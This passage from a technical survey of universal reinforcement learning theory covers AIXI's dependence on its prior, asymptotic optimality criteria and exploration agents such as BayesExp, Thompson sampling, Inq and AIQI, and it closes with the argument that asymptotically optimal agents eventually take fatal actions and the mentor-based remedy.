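Another reply is that the theorems are correct but don't reveal a fault, since AIXI is still Bayes optimal under its own prior. An agent that gives equal weight to Bandit and Threat is right to prefer 0.6 to 0.5, and if Threat were the true environment, its caution would be the best policy. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), the journal article that followed Orseau's original proof, also takes this position, describing AIXI as sometimes suboptimal but its behaviour as "still the most rational one".

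The reply is correct, but being optimal under its own prior shows little about how well AIXI performs. Under the indifference prior, every policy is optimal, including one that acts at random. An agent that is optimal under one prior can also be almost as bad as possible under another. Leike and Hutter prove this by considering a policy that minimises expected reward under an ordinary mixture. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that minimum by storing the minimising policy's actions for the first $k$ steps, where $k$ is large enough that later steps carry almost no discount weight. Because the mixture includes an environment that gives reward 1 whatever the agent does, the computable policy's expected value stays positive throughout those steps. A dogmatic prior with a low enough threshold therefore makes AIXI imitate this policy and come close to minimising expected reward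 under the ordinary mixture.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". In sequence prediction, the prior has limited influence because the data don't depend on what the predictor does, and every wrong prediction counts against the hypotheses behind it. AIXI's actions, however, determine which data it receives, so a mistaken hypothesis can lead it to avoid the actions that would prove the hypothesis wrong.

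### When refusing to explore is wise

The last reply is that asymptotic optimality is itself open to criticism, because where traps exist, an agent that tests everything will eventually test something fatal. The table shows the outcomes in Bandit and Threat for an agent that keeps to the first arm and for one that eventually tries the second.

| True environment | Keeps to the first arm | Eventually tries the second arm |
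|---|---|---|
| Bandit | earns 0.6 forever, gap 0.4 | earns 1 from then on, gap 0 |
| Threat | earns 0.6 forever, gap 0 | earns 0 from then on, gap 0 |

Until the agent pulls the second arm, its history is the same in both environments. An asymptotically optimal policy must pull this arm in Bandit with probability one, because the policy's gap would otherwise stay at 0.4. It must therefore also pull the arm in Threat, where it then loses all future reward. The criterion nevertheless counts this policy as a success in both environments and the cautious policy as a failure in Bandit. If the two environments have equal weight, the cautious policy earns an average of 0.6 per step, while the asymptotically optimal policy eventually earns 0.5.

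This is a good reason not to treat every failure of asymptotic optimality as a defect. Leike and Hutter object that even the weak criterion can force an agent to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The same objection applies to Barren. An excursion there is temporary, but it uses up all but a fraction $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight, so at late steps it is almost as bad as a trap, and an agent that has dug many times without success has good reason to stop.

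However, this caution is justified only to the extent that the danger is real. With a weight of 0.3 on Threat instead of 0.5, the second arm would be worth 0.7, and the same agent would try it at step 1. Pulling the first arm gives the agent no evidence about which weight is closer to the truth, because Bandit and Threat predict the same rewards for that arm. A dogmatic prior can also attach the threat to departures from a harmful policy, such as the one that predicts only every third bit correctly. The agent then keeps losing reward to avoid a danger that may exist only in its prior.

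## Added exploration and how fast the horizon may grow

AIXI fails to be asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments because it explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Several agents explore more, and some of them are asymptotically optimal in this class. Their guarantees depend on how fast the effective horizon grows. A growing horizon helps a Bayes agent whose class contains only ergodic MDPs. In the class of all computable environments, it makes exploration take longer, and some guarantees become impossible if the horizon grows too fast.

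### A path that opens at an unknown step

An example adapted from Leike shows how long an agent has to explore. The agent receives a reward of 0.025 per step while it stays at home. It can also set out along a path, where it receives no reward. The path is as long as the effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ at the step when the agent leaves, so walking it uses up 95% of the remaining discount weight. The agent can turn back at any point, which takes one step.

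In an environment called Closed, the path leads back home. In Open-$k$, it also leads home if the agent sets out before step $k$. If the agent sets out at step $k$ or later, the path leads to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

In Closed, staying at home is best and is worth 0.025. In Open-$k$, setting out is worth about 0.05 from step $k$ onwards, because 5% of the weight remains at the end of the path. An agent that never sets out again therefore has a gap of about 0.025 forever.

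The agent learns nothing until it reaches the end of the path. A complete walk that starts at step $t$ and ends at home rules out the environments Open-$k$ with $k\le t$, but infinitely many others remain. To succeed in all of them, the agent must keep making complete walks indefinitely, even if the true environment is Closed. The same construction works for any smaller $\varepsilon$ with a reward of $\varepsilon/2$ at home. Exploring for longer than an effective horizon is unnecessary, because the rewards beyond it carry at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight.

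Isolated exploratory actions are not enough. Suppose an agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently of its other choices. The sum of these probabilities diverges, so the agent explores infinitely often with probability one. But the probability that it explores at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ is only about $1/t^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent completes even a two-step exploratory path only finitely often.

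### Why the horizon has to grow slowly

The table shows how long a complete walk takes under three discount functions, and what share of all steps so far the walk makes up when it ends.

| Walk begins at step | $t^{-2}$ | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | $0.99^t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 steps, 95% | 69 steps, 41% | 299 steps, 75% |
| 10,000 | 190,000 steps, 95% | 608 steps, 6% | 299 steps, 3% |
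| 1,000,000 | 19 million steps, 95% | 6,000 steps, 0.6% | 299 steps, 0.03% |

With the weights $t^{-2}$, a walk that begins at step 100 lasts until about step 2,000. When each walk ends, it has taken up 95% of the agent's steps so far, so the average gap cannot converge to zero, however rarely the agent starts a walk. With the other two functions, the share of time spent on walks goes to zero if they are rare enough.

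Lattimore and Hutter turn this into a proof for the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, which are close to $t^{-2}$ and sum to $1/t$ from step $t$ onwards. In their first environment, the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0.25. Suppose a deterministic policy takes "down" at every step from $t$ to $2t$. At each step in the first half of this run, at least a quarter of the remaining weight falls on the rest of the run, so the gap is at least about $1/16$. The first half makes up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the average gap at the end of the run is at least about $1/64$. A weakly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore have only finitely many such runs.

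As in the proof about strong optimality, a second environment changes after the last of these runs. From then on, a run of "down" from any step $t$ to step $2t$ unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value stays at or below 0.5. Always taking "down" is worth at least $5/8$, since half the remaining weight falls on the run and half on the later steps, which each earn 1. The average gap therefore does not go to zero.

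Leike reports a more general theorem from Lattimore's 2013 thesis. If for some $\varepsilon$ the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ does not grow more slowly than $t$, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Therefore, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class under any power discounting, $t^{-\beta}$. The theorem does not cover policies that choose actions at random.

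### Random bursts

When the horizon is bounded, fairly simple exploration is enough for weak asymptotic optimality. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent for geometric discounting and deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $t$, it also has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of $\log t$ random actions.

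The agent eventually settles on one environment that its history never contradicts. Suppose the best policy for that environment were much worse than the true optimal policy on a share of steps that does not shrink to zero. Infinitely many bursts would then start at such steps, and each long enough burst would have a fixed positive chance of following the optimal policy for a whole effective horizon. With probability one, some burst would do so and contradict the environment the agent had settled on.

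In expectation, the bursts take up about $(\ln n)^2/2$ of the first $n$ steps, or about 95 of the first million. But the guarantee may take effect extremely late. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a burst must last 299 steps to cover the effective horizon. Bursts of this length begin only around step $e^{299}$, or about $10^{130}$.

Lattimore and Hutter expect their theorem to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log t$. They also believe AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if it explored in similar bursts.

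### BayesExp

BayesExp, another agent by Lattimore and Hutter, explores only when there is enough to learn. It measures this by information gain, which compares the weights $w(\nu\mid h)$ before some further experience $h'$ with those afterwards:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)}.$$

In the lever example with weights of 0.8 for Fair and 0.2 for Generous, the expected information gain is about 0.06 (using natural logarithms) for pulling the right lever and zero for the left. The expected total gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, $-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log w(\nu)$, which is about 0.5 here.

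BayesExp uses a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that decreases to zero and works as follows:

1. Calculate the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
2. If this is greater than $\varepsilon_t$, follow the most informative policy for all of these steps.
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes agent's action for one step.

With a threshold of 0.05, BayesExp pulls the right lever at once, even with a horizon so short that the ordinary Bayes agent would never pull it.

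The guarantee requires that $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never shrinks as $t$ increases and that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. BayesExp is then weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of its class. To see where the second condition comes from, suppose that the prior's entropy is a finite number $E$. Every burst up to step $t$ has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$, so under the mixture the agent expects at most $E/\varepsilon_t$ bursts. In the true environment $\mu$, the expected number is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large. Since no burst lasts longer than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$, the expected exploration time up to step $t$ is at most

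$$\frac{E}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{\varepsilon_t}.$$

The second condition makes this a vanishing share of $t$. Outside the bursts, the agent could not learn much from any plan within its horizon. Its predictions for every plan are therefore nearly correct, and so is its choice of action.

If $H_t(\varepsilon)$ grows more slowly than $t$ for every $\varepsilon$, the thresholds can decrease slowly enough to meet the second condition. For the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, one suitable choice is $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$. BayesExp is deterministic, so this result and Lattimore's theorem together show that, for horizons that never shrink, a deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments exactly when the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

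BayesExp's guarantee for all computable environments and Hutter's corollary for the Bayes agent in ergodic MDPs both hold under the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$. Only the corollary holds under the weights $t^{-2}$, and only BayesExp's guarantee holds under geometric weights.

### Thompson sampling

A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment $\rho$ according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, and then draws again. Here too, $\varepsilon_t$ decreases to zero. Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class and any discount function. It therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments under the conditions given earlier.

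Drawing at random helps in the lever example, where the short-sighted Bayes agent never finds out that it is in Generous. The Thompson agent starts with a 20% chance of drawing Generous. If it does, it pulls the right lever. As long as it draws only Fair, it learns nothing and the chance stays at 20%, so the probability of drawing Fair ten times in a row is about 11%.

Leike gives a general version of this argument. If the agent draws an environment with a higher optimal value than the true one, it usually receives less reward than it expects, and that environment loses weight. An environment with a lower optimal value may predict correctly while the agent follows the best policy for that environment, as Fair does when the agent pulls left. But the agent sometimes draws the true environment or one like it, and the better rewards it then receives are evidence against the lower-value environment.

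This reasoning is hard to make precise when rewards are random, so Leike's proof instead uses the posterior-weighted average distance between each environment's predictions and the mixture's under the agent's own policy. The distance between two predictions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. The expected average distance goes to zero as the agent learns. A finite set of environments also eventually holds nearly all the posterior weight, so the agent rarely draws one from outside this set.

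Now suppose the average distance has shrunk to $F$, and both the true environment $\mu$ and another environment $\rho$ have a weight of at least $q$. Each then differs from the mixture by at most $F/q$, so they differ from each other by at most $2F/q$. The agent is about to draw one of the two with probability at least $q$ each. Under either of their best policies, the predictions of $\mu$ and $\rho$ for the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps can therefore differ by at most

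$$D = \frac{2F}{q^2}.$$

If they differed more, the difference under the agent's own policy would exceed $2F/q$. For example, with $F = 0.0001$ and $q = 0.1$, $D$ is 0.02.

Switching between $\mu$ and $\rho$ changes the value of each environment's best policy by at most $D$, apart from rewards beyond the horizon. The best policy for $\rho$ does at least as well in $\rho$ as the best policy for $\mu$. Its value in $\mu$ is therefore at most $2D + 2\varepsilon_t$ below the optimal value. In the example, $2D$ is about 0.04, and $2\varepsilon_t$ vanishes.

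Leike proves by example that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. The path that opens at an unknown step is another such example. Let the class contain Closed and every Open-$k$, and let Closed be the true environment. After a complete walk that began at step $s$, Open-$(s+1)$ keeps at least its prior weight until the next complete walk. At each draw before that next walk, the agent therefore has at least this fixed chance of picking Open-$(s+1)$ and setting out. So it makes infinitely many complete walks with probability one.

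With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent has 298 steps left after the first step of a walk. Turning back would be worth about 0.025 and continuing is worth about 0.001, so the gap exceeds 0.02 infinitely often. The expected gap still goes to zero, because each walk rules out more environments and walks become less and less likely.

With the weights $t^{-2}$, the same agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. A walk from step $t$ to step $20t$ raises the average gap to at least about 0.011 by its end, and this happens infinitely often. Leike's theorem concerns the expected gap, and the version for weak asymptotic optimality is false under this discount function, although Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

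### Optimism

Leike also mentions the optimistic agents of Peter Sunehag and Hutter. The simplest such agent considers a finite class of deterministic environments. It chooses the one with the highest optimal value, regardless of its weight, and follows the best policy for it. If an observation or reward contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and chooses again.

In a class of $N$ environments, at most $N-1$ can be contradicted, because the true environment never is. After the last contradiction, every prediction of the chosen environment comes true, so the agent receives the optimal value of that environment, which was at least as high as the true optimal value when the agent chose. The agent also stays optimal at later steps. If the true environment had a better option later, following the same actions up to that point and then taking that option would have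 given the true environment a higher value at the time of the choice, and the agent would have chosen that environment instead. This argument works for any fixed discount function.

An optimistic agent that considers Bandit and Threat pulls the second arm immediately, even if Threat has a weight of 99.9%, so a dogmatic prior doesn't stop it from exploring. But in an infinite class, an agent with this simple form of optimism can explore forever. In Closed, some environment Open-$k$ always fits the agent's history and has a higher optimal value, so the agent keeps walking along the path.

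### Inq

An agent with a strong guarantee must explore infinitely often, but never commit to exploring for so long that its value drops noticeably. Cohen and colleagues' Inq (short for "inquisitive") does this by deciding at every step whether to continue exploring.

Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over $m$ steps. At each step, Inq may take the first action of a new expedition or the next action of one that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. For each of these possibilities, the probability is

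$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected information gain at its start and $\eta$ is a positive constant. Otherwise, Inq takes the Bayes agent's action. There are at most $m$ possibilities for each $m$, so the total probability of exploring is at most the sum of $1/(m(m+1))$ over all $m$, which is 1.

The proof that Inq succeeds has three steps:

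1. The prior has finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information in expectation. (Cohen and colleagues use the weights $2^{-(1+\delta)K(\nu)}$ for some $\delta>0$, rescaled to add up to 1, to ensure this.) If an $m$-step expedition kept a probability of at least $c$ at infinitely many steps, Inq would have a chance of at least $c^m$ of completing it each time. The expected gains would then add up to infinity, so all these probabilities must go to zero.
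2. The probability of an expedition goes to zero only if its expected information gain does. Eventually no $m$-step plan has much left to teach, so the mixture predicts the results of every such plan correctly.
3. If the horizon is bounded, a single $m$ covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight at every step. The Bayes agent's actions are then nearly optimal, and Inq almost always takes them.

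Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes. It was the first agent proved to have this property. The Thompson agent follows its sampled policy for a whole horizon, so its value drops each time it sets out on a useless walk. Inq's value stays high even then, because it will probably abandon the walk at the next step. But this also means that its long expeditions rarely succeed. Inq continues any particular ten-step expedition with a probability of at most $1/1{,}100$ per step. From these draws alone, the chance of completing it is less than one in $10^{30}$.

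The proof does not work for a growing horizon. Suppose, for example, that at step $t$ the agent's error in predicting the next $k$ steps is $k/t$, or 1 if $k$ exceeds $t$. For any fixed $k$ the error goes to zero. But an agent with the weights $t^{-2}$ needs to predict about the next $19t$ steps, and that error is always 1. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq fails in this case. They also suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

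### AIQI

The agents described so far use models of the environment. Kim and Lee present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which instead directly predicts the discounted return over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$, for each action it could take now if it then behaves as it usually does.

The predictor learns from returns that AIQI inserts into its own history. The return from a given step becomes known only $H$ steps later, so AIQI cannot insert the most recent returns. It therefore inserts a return only at every $N$-th step, with $N\ge H$, and runs $N$ predictors in parallel, one for each position in the $N$-step cycle. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it acts at random.

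Kim and Lee prove that for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$ and suitable settings, AIQI's gap eventually stays within $\varepsilon$, up to an arbitrarily small margin, with probability one. No deterministic policy can achieve this for an $\varepsilon$ below $1/4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem allows the following settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, $\tau$ | at most 0.0001 |
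| Number of return levels, $M$ | at least 10,000 |
| Length of the predicted return, $H$ | 917 steps |
| Distance between inserted returns, $N$ | at least 1,307 steps |

Because $\tau$ never falls, AIQI keeps a fixed positive chance of carrying out any plan of a given length, so it needs no exploration bursts. For the same reason, it never stops making random mistakes, which is why the theorem allows a gap of $\varepsilon$. The waiting times can again be enormous. With two actions and $\tau=0.0001$, a particular sequence of 29 random actions occurs about once in $10^{125}$ steps.

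The guarantee depends on a grain-of-truth condition, which requires the predictors' classes to include the true distribution of returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own behavior and therefore on the predictors. Kim and Lee show that a reflective oracle makes it possible to meet this condition for a large class of environments. The theorem also covers non-geometric discount functions, provided that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ eventually stays below some constant less than 1.

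AIQI is not self-optimizing. Suppose an episode gives reward 1 if the agent takes action 1 at every step, 0.2 if it starts with any other action, and 0 if it starts with action 1 but later deviates. An earlier policy often started with action 1 but completed the series in only a tenth of those episodes. If AIQI takes over from this policy, it predicts a reward of 0.1 for starting with action 1 and 0.2 for the alternatives, so it avoids the best plan. Given the same history, the Bayes agent would work out the reward for completing the series.

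| Agent | Guarantee | Environment class | Condition on the discount function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | weak | all deterministic computable environments | geometric |
| BayesExp | weak | all computable environments | horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than $t$ |
| Thompson sampling | in mean | all computable environments | none |
| Optimistic agent, simplest form | gap of zero from some step on | finite classes of deterministic environments | none |
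| Inq | strong | all computable environments | bounded horizon |
| AIQI | strong, up to $\varepsilon$ | any class that meets the grain-of-truth condition | weights fall at least geometrically |

### Experiments in grid worlds

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues used AIXIjs to compare asymptotically optimal agents in small grid worlds. Cohen and colleagues later used the same conventions to test Inq. They averaged over 50 simulations and used a discount factor of 0.99. The agents planned with a search that looked six steps ahead and drew 600 samples. One grid cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered the cell.

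In 10-by-10 grids, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. In 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp did equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the short search. If the Thompson agent draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it sees no reward within reach and moves at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new cells.

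These results provide little evidence about the theorems. With a discount factor of 0.99, a six-step search covers only about 6% of the remaining discount weight. Exploring a grid world also amounts to visiting new cells, and Thompson sampling's disadvantage came from the approximation.

### Agents that try everything

In the Bandit and Threat example, an asymptotically optimal agent eventually pulls the second arm even if this ends all future reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that this danger is general. Under an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one.

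The main step in the argument is that the agent must try a fatal action, whatever evidence it has. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step and has watched a thousand identical robots press a red button and break down. The class of all computable environments still contains one that is consistent with these observations but in which the button gives this robot a reward of 1 forever. The robot therefore faces the same choice as between Bandit and Threat, and it must eventually press the button, even in environments where this is fatal, unless it loses the ability to do so.

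The argument works only if the robot's reward has room for improvement, because a robot that already earned almost 1 per step could ignore the button and still have a gap close to zero. The argument also does not apply to ergodic MDPs, where every action is reversible.

Suppose the environment with the harmless button has a weight of $2^{-30}$, about one in a billion, and predicts every percept correctly until the robot presses the button. Until then, its weight never drops below this value. If a Thompson agent draws a new environment every 300 steps, it presses the button after at most about $3\times10^{11}$ steps on average, or ten years at a thousand steps per second. A Bayes agent with the same weights would never press the button.

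Cohen, Catt and Hutter's remedy is to give up asymptotic optimality and let a mentor do the exploring. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. Otherwise it acts on what it has learned. Its performance provably approaches the mentor's.

This makes exploration only as safe and thorough as the mentor. A mentor who knows the second arm is harmless in Bandit can demonstrate it, and one who knows it is fatal in Threat will avoid it. But if the mentor keeps to the first arm out of ignorance, Mentee may do the same in Bandit and earn 0.6 per step instead of 1.
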